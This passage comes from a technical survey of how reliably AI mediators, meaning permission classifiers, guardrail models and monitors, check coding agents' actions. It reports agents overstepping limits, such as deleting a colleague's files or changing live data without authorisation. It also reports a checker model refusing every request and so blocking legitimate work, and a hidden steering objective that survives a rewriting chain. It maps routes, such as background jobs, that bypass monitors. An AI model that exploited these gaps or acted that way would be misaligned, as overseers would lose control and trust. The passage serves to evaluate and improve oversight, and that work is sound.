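Like traces, these tools could lose their value if developers train on their results. When Wong and colleagues penalised a model according to a probe's score, training first favoured behaviour the probe already missed, then changed the model's internal representations so that the score fell. Earlier work had suggested that changing the representations in this way required more direct pressure than an ordinary penalty on the reward.

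In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that do this translation, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

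## Gaps in coverage, lost context and shared errors

A system with an accurate mediator can still be unreliable. Some actions may never reach the mediator, it may lack the information to judge the rest, and a backup mediator may make the same mistakes.

### Actions that no mediator checks

An agent can delete a file through a tool server, with a command, or by scheduling a job that runs an hour later. A mediator that covers only one of these routes gives no protection on the others. *guardscope*, a measurement framework from November 2026, lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, from none to one in the operating system. The researchers worked out which routes each arrangement checks. The table shows four arrangements and leaves out routes where the setup determines whether a route is checked.

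| Where the control sits | Routes checked, of 15 | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over HTTP | 1 | Full content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | Full content of each request |
| Inside the harness | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| In the kernel | 13 | File paths and network addresses |

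The kernel is the core of the operating system and handles every file and network operation. A control in the kernel can therefore cover nearly everything, but it receives only low-level details. It may detect that a process opened a file, but not which of the model's tool calls caused this or what the user had asked for. Among the products the researchers classified, gateways were the largest group, and only one product enforced rules in the kernel.

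Five routes, including jobs handed to a scheduler and background processes that outlive the command that started them, bypass every control above the kernel. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks gives more information about the actions the harness already checks, but covers none of these five routes.

The researchers then tested real products by replaying the same 15 actions in each arrangement, with no language model involved. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and an action counted as unchecked if the sensor recorded it but the control had made no decision about it. A harness with its own permission checks and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials. A kernel-level product called ActPlane checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls, because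 it watches only some of the operations that pass through the kernel. Running both would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

These tests used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the table comes from analysing the designs. "Checked" means only that the control made a decision, and that decision may have been wrong.

Mediators that read text can have the same problem. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026), a set of notes for software testers, warns that a background task may skip the safety gateway and call the model unless the operator blocks direct calls.

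### Auto mode on 128 ambiguous requests

Claude Code's auto mode has a coverage gap by design, since edits inside the project folder skip its classifier. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on 128 mostly vague requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old branches. One request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". An answer key listed what each request covered and which similar items, such as a colleague's job, the agent had to leave alone. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

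| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Authorised actions | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| 160 that reached the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

The test environment kept its lists of jobs, services and stored files in the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the list instead. This had the same effect as deleting the file, but the agent wasn't trying to avoid the classifier.

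The file edits account for 51 of the 115 misses. But even if the classifier had reviewed them, and had missed the same share as it did of the other unauthorised actions, the overall miss rate would still have been about 70%. The gap probably matters most for projects whose files control live servers, because an automated system may apply a change before anyone reviews it. The gap remained in October 2026, when *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested a later version of Claude Code.

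The 81.0% isn't comparable with the 17% that Anthropic measured on ordinary work, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their labels, which another Claude model assigned by comparing each action with the answer key, also contain some error. A person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 44.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three coding products. Claude Code's checker missed 54% of the unauthorised actions, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%. Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. Codex and Qwen Code blocked a larger share of authorised actions than of unauthorised ones. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the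 three products, so there is no good evidence from these tasks that the checkers could distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones.

### When the mediator returns no verdict

An action can also go unchecked because the mediator is down or takes too long to answer. If the system fails open, the action goes ahead. If a mediator with 95% recall is unavailable 1% of the time and outages are random, recall falls only to about 94%. But outages may coincide with heavy traffic or with an attacker's attempt to overload the service, and then the average is a poor measure of the risk.

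AI in Testing Daily recommends that when a check fails to complete, the system should block the action (fail closed) and log the failure. Claude Code's auto mode also fails closed. This can interrupt work. If 0.5% of checks time out independently and the system doesn't retry them, an agent that needs 200 checks has about a 63% chance of at least one needless block.

A refusal can have the same effect as an outage. Yang and colleagues re-sent Claude Code's recorded requests to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, in place of Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24 unauthorised actions, which an operator who measured only misses would have mistaken for better judgement. On 224 authorised actions from another benchmark, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

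A mediator may also be running without enforcing anything. To rule this out, the guardscope researchers began every run by attempting an action the policy forbids, and continued only after the control refused it. Operators could run the same test after each restart.

### Rules that nobody gave the mediator

In one task from Yang and colleagues' study, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The agent tries to delete a colleague's file, and the checker approves. The answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but neither the agent nor the checker had this rule. Of the 143 unauthorised actions in the study, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results.

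Ji and colleagues say their answer key mechanically applies the limits in each request. If Yang and colleagues are right that most of those limits were unstated, much of the 81.0% in the April result reflects missing information, and even a better classifier would have had to guess.

To test this, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request, naming the environment, the owner and, in most cases, the software component the agent could touch. Each checker then judged the same recorded actions again.

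| Checker | Misses before | Misses after | Wrongful blocks before | Wrongful blocks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas moving a threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. (Claude Code's starting rate differs from the earlier 54% because the same checker gave different verdicts on a second pass.) The added sentence helped the agents even more. They proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 new runs, so the checkers had nothing to catch. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the added rules from the answer key, and real users would write incomplete ones.

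The study also bears on Anthropic's finding that auto mode's classifier did worse when it also received tool results and the agent's prose. In a common test with nine models, Yang and colleagues found that tool results didn't help when the request left out the rules. The miss rate was 58% without tool results and 62% with them. When the request stated the rules, tool results cut misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest for cancelled jobs, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. In those cases, the command contains only a job number, and the owner's name appears only in an earlier tool result. A classifier can use that name only if it knows that ownership matters, which may explain part of Anthropic's finding. But the study put no hostile text in the checkers' input, so it can't show whether the gain outweighs the risk of prompt injection.

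A reviewer with complete information can still make the wrong decision. In one run with the rules stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 unauthorised actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them. Most of its explanations were that the possible damage was small or reversible. The reviewer's approval rule let low risk outweigh missing permission.

### A hidden aim that survives rewriting

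A chain of models can also lose the origin of an instruction. Li tested this in July 2026 with 25 fictional choices between two products or services. Each option was better in one respect, and the user said both mattered equally. The system had a hidden objective to steer the user towards one option, and permission to conceal this, invent drawbacks and apply pressure.

In the direct version, GPT-5.6 Sol received the user's question and the objective, and answered. In the mediated version, the same model ran three times in different roles:

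1. The "Id" received the question and the objective, and wrote down a motivation and an emotional state.
2. The "Censor" received only the motivation, and rewrote it to be truthful and to respect the user's freedom to choose.
3. The "Superego" received the question, the emotional state and the rewritten intention, and answered the user. It never received the original objective.

In one case, the user was choosing between two language courses. Course M had 8 live sessions and 12 practice drills, while Course K had 5 live sessions and 18 drills. The hidden target was K, but the direct reply recommended M. In the mediated version, the Censor removed a plan to play down K's smaller number of live sessions but kept the aim of recommending K. The Superego then recommended K and mentioned that it had three fewer live sessions.

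Li made each option the target in turn and ran every combination five times, for 500 replies in all. The score is the share of replies that recommended the target minus the share that recommended the other option. A model that always recommended the same option would score zero, because each option was the target equally often.

| | Recommended the target | Recommended the other option | No clear choice | Score |
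|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 14.8% | 30.4% | 54.8% | −0.156 |
| Mediated | 26.0% | 6.4% | 67.6% | +0.196 |

The difference was 0.352, with a 95% interval from 0.256 to 0.448, and it was positive in 22 of the 25 choices. About two-thirds of the difference came from fewer recommendations against the target. Most mediated replies recommended neither option.

The Censor removed dishonest methods as instructed, but its instructions didn't include removing the bias. A mediator that read only the final reply about the courses would find accurate statements and a disclosed drawback, and would have little reason to flag it. Detecting the bias would require a record of the whole chain, or a test like Li's that swaps the target and checks whether the advice changes too.

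The experiment can't show that rewriting caused the shift, because the two versions also differed in their prompts, the number of model calls, the amount of computation and the presence of an emotional state. The direct prompt's open call for fabrication may have made the model less likely to comply, in which case a politely worded objective might have worked just as well without the chain. Li suggests testing this by giving the direct model only the preferred option, without the manipulative instructions. The results come from one model and invented choices, and the people or models that classified the replies may have known which version each came from. Li measured only what the model recommended, not whether it would persuade anyone.

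### How often two mediators miss the same thing

An operator who worries about misses may add a second mediator and let either one block. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same items. Suppose each misses a share q of forbidden items, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they are identical. Counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0, each mediator's result has variance q(1 − q). The correlation is the amount by which joint misses exceed the q² expected by chance, divided by that variance. Rearranging gives

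share missed by both = q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each mediator misses 10% of forbidden items (q = 10%) and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 1% of forbidden items get past both, so the second mediator catches nine-tenths of what the first misses. With ρ = 0.5, 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5% get past both, and the second mediator catches fewer than half of the first's misses. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share that gets past both, to 1.9%.

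Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models agree than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of yes-or-no questions. If the actual figure is 91%, the score is 0.5, because 91% is halfway from 82% to 100%. For two equally accurate models on such questions, this basic score equals ρ in the formula. The researchers' measure extends it to multiple-choice questions and uses the probability a model gives to each answer.

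In a comparison of 130 models on two sets of difficult questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. As mediators improve, their error rate, q, should therefore fall, but the correlation between their errors, ρ, may rise and cancel part of the benefit of having two. The models tested were openly available, dated from 2025 or earlier, and answered multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect for current mediators is unknown.

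Models also judge similar models more leniently. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%. Across all judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, and this relationship weakened but remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A judge that makes the same error as the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer as correct.

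### Models that judge their own work

The checker most similar to a model is the model itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code or take actions and then rate the results, either later in the same conversation or in a new one. When models rated code in a new conversation, a working patch would outscore a faulty one in 99% of random pairs. When a model rated its patch in the same reply that produced it, the figure fell to 89%, mainly because it gave its faulty patches higher ratings. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection.

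Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The bias appeared when the code was in the model's own earlier turn, and extra reasoning didn't reliably reduce it. Ordinary testing can also miss it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same format, the figure was 99%, so a developer who tested a self-checking system on another model's code would overestimate how well it checks its own.

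Moving the action and the record into a new conversation avoids most of the problem, and Auto mode and Auto-review already use a separate check. But a new conversation doesn't remove mistakes that come from shared training. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model as agent and checker, and Claude Code and Codex each used two models from the same company. OpenAI also monitors its internal coding agents with one of its own models.

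### What mixing model families can achieve

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports using a mediator from another developer, because it found that errors are substantially more correlated between models that share a developer or a base architecture. But a different developer may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of judge at grading work against written criteria. The errors were correlated even across the two kinds of judge and across companies, and combining the two kinds in a cascade brought only small gains.

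He and Yu (2026) report a much larger benefit in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*. In their system, a panel of models from different families votes on each change an agent proposes to cloud infrastructure. The models have different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some can veto a change. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model, and added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk.

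The result can't be attributed to mixing model families alone, because the panel also had more models, specialist roles and vetoes. If three models each approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, made independent mistakes and could each block a change, they would together approve about 0.6%. Reaching the reported rate would therefore take a larger panel, or specialists that catch more than the single model did. The result also leaves out ambiguous scenarios, which caused most of the trouble for the coding products. Vetoes can also block more harmless actions, since two mediators that each wrongly block 1% of them will together block up to 2%.

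A varied panel also can't make up for information that none of its members receive. When Yang and colleagues gave nine models the original, incomplete requests, the model that best separated authorised from unauthorised actions still missed 29% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 30% of the authorised ones. Adding the missing rules reduced misses for every model. An operator choosing a second mediator should consider what information it will receive as well as who made it. For example, a check that can look up who owns a file may catch mistakes that a panel of models reading the same incomplete request would all make.

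## How accurate mediators are in tests

A mediator's error rate can differ greatly from one test to another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of medical questions, found that Google's guardrail model ShieldGemma-2B blocked more than 98% of harmful questions and only 1.3% of harmless ones. On TRACE, a general benchmark also from 2026, the same model was among the worst of 18 and flagged a lot of harmless text.

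### How a benchmark is built

To build a guardrail benchmark, researchers choose a policy, collect items such as prompts and replies, and label each item as allowed or forbidden. They then run the mediator on every item and compare its verdicts with the labels. If the mediator produces a score, they must also choose a threshold.

The labels used to test mediators can be wrong, which distorts the results. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 items taken from nine older datasets and relabelled under a single policy with 15 categories of harm. Three language models from different companies disagreed on 12,327 items (38%) about whether the item was unsafe or which categories it fell under, and people had to decide. If 5 of every 100 items labelled unsafe are actually harmless, a perfect mediator will appear to miss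 5% of unsafe items. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a benchmark with this fault, but the claim comes from the developers of a guardrail model whose score improves when they correct the labels.

The mix of items matters too. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If 46% of a benchmark's items are unsafe, a mediator that flags everything has a recall of 100%, a precision of 46% and an F1 score of 63%. If only 5% are unsafe, the same mediator's F1 score is under 10%. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between benchmarks with different shares of unsafe items.

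*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to set the threshold. The first maximises the sum of recall and the share of harmless items that pass. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful item, so the mediator catches all of them. It may still miss new harmful items, and one known harmful item with an unusually low score can make the mediator flag many harmless ones.

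### Eighteen guardrail models on TRACE

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guardrail models on prompts, reasoning traces and final replies. The researchers work at a Saudi university and the oil company Aramco, and built none of the guardrail models. They took 1,993 prompts, 57% of them unsafe, from two public collections and had four language models answer them, including two altered versions that rarely refuse. This produced 5,000 complete sets of prompt, trace and reply, which three other language models labelled by majority vote. People stepped in when these models could not quote a passage to support a label.

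The table gives F1 scores for seven of the models.

| Guardrail model | Prompts | Reasoning traces | Final replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 75.7% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 59.6% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 73.1% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 66.5% | 50.7% | 62.9% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 49.4% | 53.9% | 50.4% |
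| Average of all 18 | 75.8% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Traces were the hardest to judge, probably because developers train most of these models on prompts and final replies. Since 46% of the traces were unsafe, a mediator that flagged every trace would have scored 63%. The average model did only slightly better, and six scored below 60%.

Even the best models made many mistakes. PolyGuard-8B missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and flagged 9.1% of harmless ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 13.7% of unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of harmless ones. When prompts were disguised in one way, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 score on the resulting traces fell to 38.9%, and PolyGuard-8B's fell to 15.3%.

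Three of the model families also explain their verdicts, but the evidence they cited overlapped very little with the passages the labels were based on. The best overlap score was 14.9%, so a person reviewing a flag may have to search the whole text for the problem.

The ranking may favour some models. One of the three labelling models belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, and so do the base models of the three guardrails that did best on traces. Goel and colleagues found that models tend to judge similar models more leniently and make the same mistakes as them. One of the three guardrails, Octopus, was also trained on the dataset that supplied TRACE's unsafe prompts.

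### Suspicious wording and blank inputs

A mediator can flag a harmful request because of its wording, without recognising the harm. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in 15 models that accept text, images, audio and video. The benchmark has 183,977 items from 37 sources.

One test paired harmless pictures, recordings and videos with stock instructions that often appear in collections of attacks. None of the combinations was unsafe, but on average the models flagged 46% of those with pictures, 29% of those with audio and 39% of those with video. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best models overall, flagged 37% of those with pictures, 15% with audio and 59% with video.

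In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the content of unsafe items with filler, such as a blank image or silence. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 99% of the image items and all of the text and audio items. On ordinary unsafe items, it had scored 83.8 out of 100, compared with 73.6 for OmniGuard-7B, a dedicated guardrail. But it passed only 7% of ordinary harmless questions about images, so most of that score came from flagging nearly everything. A benchmark made up mainly of unsafe items would rank it above a more useful mediator.

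OmniGuard-7B was much less sensitive to wording, with false positive rates of 3%, 2% and 8% on the stock instructions. However, it caught only 8% of the items in which a harmless text and a harmless picture together make a harmful request. Its false positive rates may be low partly because it flags few items of any kind.

Training a model as a guardrail can make it more sensitive to wording. When Wang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-Omni-30B, its score for detecting attacks rose from 67.7 to 88.9, but it passed only 65.3% of harmless items with suspicious wording, down from 81.7%. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and the team trained three of the 15 models it tested. The top-ranked model, MiMo-V2.5, is a general-purpose model that neither Alibaba nor the team trained.

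### One guardrail or several specialists

Mo and colleagues used GuardZoo to test whether a group of specialised guardrails works better than a single general one. Their system, RouteGuard, has a router that sends each conversation to one or more of five small models, which specialise in agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks. RouteGuard reports every violation the models find. If the router classifies a conversation as harmless, no specialist checks it, so any violation the router misses at this stage goes unreported, as in a cascade.

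The researchers trained RouteGuard and several general guardrails on items from seven of GuardZoo's nine sources. They then tested the guardrails on other items from those seven sources and on items from the two held-out sources.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, familiar sources | F1, familiar sources | Accuracy, new sources | F1, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, trained on GuardZoo | 89.0% | 91.3% | 81.5% | 36.9% |
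| Llama Guard 3 (8B), trained on GuardZoo | 88.2% | 90.5% | 84.8% | 66.1% |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 91.5% | 87.1% | 66.3% |

On familiar sources, training improved accuracy much more than specialisation did. Training raised Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy from 76.1% to 89.0%, and RouteGuard's specialisation added only 0.2 points more.

On new sources, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell by 7.5 points, but its F1 score fell by more than 54 points. Accuracy understates the decline because most of the new items were harmless. The published scores imply that passing every item would have been right at least 76% of the time, and that the trained Qwen3Guard-8B caught at most about 35% of the unsafe items.

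RouteGuard's clearest advantage is in naming the type of violation, where it scored 53.0% on new sources, against 46.4% for Llama Guard 3. The two had almost the same F1 score for separating safe from unsafe items. Mo and colleagues built both the benchmark and the system that came first on it, so an outside test would be valuable.

### Other languages and unfamiliar policies

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites two guardrail models, one advertised for 17 languages and the other for 119, but notes that their training data relies heavily on machine translation from English. Translated examples teach a model what an English speaker's threat looks like in another language, but may leave out insults and dangers specific to the places where people speak it.

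Results vary widely between languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) ran guardrail models on 669,280 requests to write misinformation. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 10% of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often 30–50% or more in other languages. Even the higher rates are low, perhaps because misinformation fits poorly into the fixed list of 13 hazards that the model checks for. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found that every family of models scored highest in English, where the best reached 98.6%. Testing only in English would therefore have overstated how well the models work in the other languages.

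Models don't always score higher in English. On TRACE, 17 of the 18 models had higher F1 scores in Chinese than in English for prompts and final replies, and all 18 did for traces. The models may be better at judging Chinese text, but F1 also rises with the share of unsafe items, so the scores could be higher because the Chinese half has a larger share of them.

Mediators can also be less accurate when they apply a policy unlike the one they were trained on. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on two sets of forbidden instructions. The model flagged 85% of a hand-picked set but only 54% of prompt injections aimed at AI agents, with similar false positive rates (9% and 10%). A model trained to recognise harmful content may not flag an instruction to send a file, even if the user never asked to send it.

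Training a model on policies helps mainly with similar policies. In *UniGuard* (2026), this training raised the model's score from 64.8 to 70.3 on a benchmark with the same kind of policy but barely changed its scores on two others. A better test of whether a mediator follows its policy is to change the policy and keep the item the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this with images that one policy allows and another forbids, so a mediator that ignores the policy will be wrong under one of them.

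### Precision when dangerous actions are rare

About half the items in a benchmark like TRACE are unsafe, but in ordinary use the share is usually tiny. This share is the base rate. If it is π, and the mediator has recall r and false positive rate f, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for auto mode, its own product. The table applies those rates to 10,000 actions at three base rates.

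| Dangerous actions | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |

The mediator performs equally well in every row, but there are fewer dangerous actions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, Anthropic would have to reduce the false positive rate to about 0.08% for half the alarms to be correct. A precision of 17% is tolerable if a false alarm only makes the agent try another way, but much less tolerable if every alarm wakes an engineer.

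Precision falls when unsafe prompts are rarer, and it falls more for mediators with higher false positive rates. PolyGuard-8B had a precision of 91.9% on TRACE's prompts. With the same error rates and 1 unsafe prompt in 1,000, its precision would be about 1%.

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, traces it to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, who argued that intrusion detection software needs a very low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher finds that the field still hadn't settled how low the false alarm rate must be.

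Assuming a high base rate can also make a mediator look more precise than it would be in practice. *StepShield* (2026) calculates a precision of 60% for a language model that catches 95.4% of rogue agent runs and wrongly flags 5.6% of the others, assuming that 8.1% of runs are rogue. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe evasion of monitoring in only 1.9% of sessions in a public collection. At that base rate, the same model's precision would be about 25%.

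### What 52 cases can show

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses among 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Nine misses would be an unlikely but possible result at either end of that range. If the true rate were 9%, about 4% of samples this size would contain nine or more misses, and if it were 30%, about 3% would contain nine or fewer.

The false positive rate is much more certain because Anthropic measured it on 10,000 actions. The same calculation gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

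If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the uncertain miss rate has little effect on precision, which would be about 19% with a miss rate of 9% and about 15% with a miss rate of 30%. But at the higher miss rate, more than three times as many dangerous actions would get through, which matters far more to someone whose database an agent might delete.

Narrowing the range to about 3 points either side of 17% would take around 600 overeager actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is overeager, Anthropic would have to examine about 600,000 actions to find that many. Researchers therefore often use synthetic cases, which are plentiful but may differ from real ones.

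### Calibration

An operator might want to block only when the mediator is confident and send doubtful cases to a person. This requires a well-calibrated mediator. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines calibration as the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated mediator gives verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90% of them are correct.

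A common measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort N verdicts into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group b, and weight it by the number of verdicts n_b in the group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose a mediator gives 800 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 200 with 60% confidence, of which 50% are right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 percentage points.

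Accurate classifiers can be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard was among the most accurate guardrail models tested, but that it relatively often gave wrong answers with more than 90% confidence. If human reviewers are sent only the low-confidence cases, they won't see those errors.

Extreme confidence also makes a threshold hard to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guardrail that reasons before it answers. Practically all of its scores (99.8%) were close to 0 or 1, and when the researchers limited false positives to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A version without reasoning had a calibration error of 4.3%, which a simple correction reduced to 1.5%.

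General-purpose models can disagree about how serious a problem is even when they all notice it. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of 2,904 coding sessions from 1 to 10. In one session, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran a full production process that changed live data. The reference rating for this session was 8, while GPT-5.5 rated it 7, Claude Opus 4.8 rated it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated it 2. If an operator had set alerts for ratings of 7 or higher, GPT-5.5 would have triggered one for this session, but neither Claude model would have.

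Averaging ratings from different models worked better than averaging repeated ratings from one model, because repetition reduces random variation but not the model's overall tendency to rate high or low. The reference ratings also came from language models, so the study measures agreement with those models more than correctness. The company's staff checked 100 of the ratings by hand and agreed with 99.

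### Predicting when a guardrail is wrong

Some companies promise customers that no employee will read their messages, which leaves nobody to check the guardrail's verdicts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) proposes using a second model, which reads the message and the guardrail's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. The researchers, all three from Microsoft, tested it with three guardrails from other companies on 13 datasets. When testing on each dataset, they used only the other 12 for training or examples, to imitate unfamiliar traffic.

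| Guardrail | Verdicts that were correct | Correct predictions by the best checker |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 (2B) | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% |

The best checker in each case was GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples. These gains are less surprising than they look, because a guardrail's verdict is either "safe" or "unsafe", so predicting that it is wrong amounts to giving the opposite verdict. The checker is in effect a second, larger guardrail, and an operator able to run it on everything could use its verdicts instead.

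Cheaper checkers may be more practical, and they also give a probability, but those probabilities were poorly calibrated on new datasets. Even the best checker had a calibration error of about 21 percentage points, so an operator can't use the probabilities to estimate how often a guardrail is wrong overall.

The checkers were better at ranking verdicts by reliability. Between 33% and 44% of all verdicts were wrong, depending on the guardrail. Faulkner and colleagues could reduce the error rate to 15% by keeping only the 38% to 52% of verdicts that the best checker ranked highest. The rest could go to a more expensive check. But the researchers could choose this cut-off because they knew the right answers. An operator who can't read the messages would have to set it using other data and hope that the error rate stays similar.

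### The Apollo retest

The most recent miss rate for auto mode also comes from synthetic cases. Apollo Research, an outside company, designed the attacks and ran the retest, in which the rate fell from 12% to 7%. These figures come from Anthropic, which developed auto mode. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the exercise but gives no error rates.

The 7% combines attacks that Apollo Research had shown to Anthropic with others that Apollo kept secret. Anthropic could prepare for the attacks it had seen, so the secret ones are the better test. Among the secret attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12% of the secret attacks too, the new one would miss about 6% + 0.02 × 88%, or just under 8%. The improvement therefore seems to extend to attacks that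 Anthropic had not seen.

Anthropic warns that the 7% is not auto mode's miss rate in ordinary use. That rate could be higher or lower, because two effects work in opposite directions. An attack aimed at a weak point is harder to catch, but an openly malicious action is easier to recognise than an honest misunderstanding of what the user wanted. The original tests suggest the second effect, since the classifier missed a smaller share of synthetic data thefts than of real overeager actions.

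Neither company says how many attacks the retest used, so outsiders can't calculate the margin of error. Anthropic also doesn't report a false positive rate for the strengthened classifier. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from blocking more actions of every kind, although the classifier also received new information about the project, which can reduce both false positives and missed attacks.

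## AI mediators compared with human reviewers

A mediator that misses some dangerous actions can still make an agent safer if the person it replaces misses more. For coding agents, that person is usually the user.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention people experience when they have to approve many requests, most of them harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. But they reject 39% of plans, which describe how the agent will do a whole task. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

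That contrast is weak evidence on its own. If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97%, and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence. Of Claude Code's users, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of Codex users let the agent run any command that began with "python". Frequent prompts can therefore leave people less protected by leading them to switch the prompts off.

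Developers also report approving agents' actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often did this for at least one of seven kinds of action. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This link remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more.

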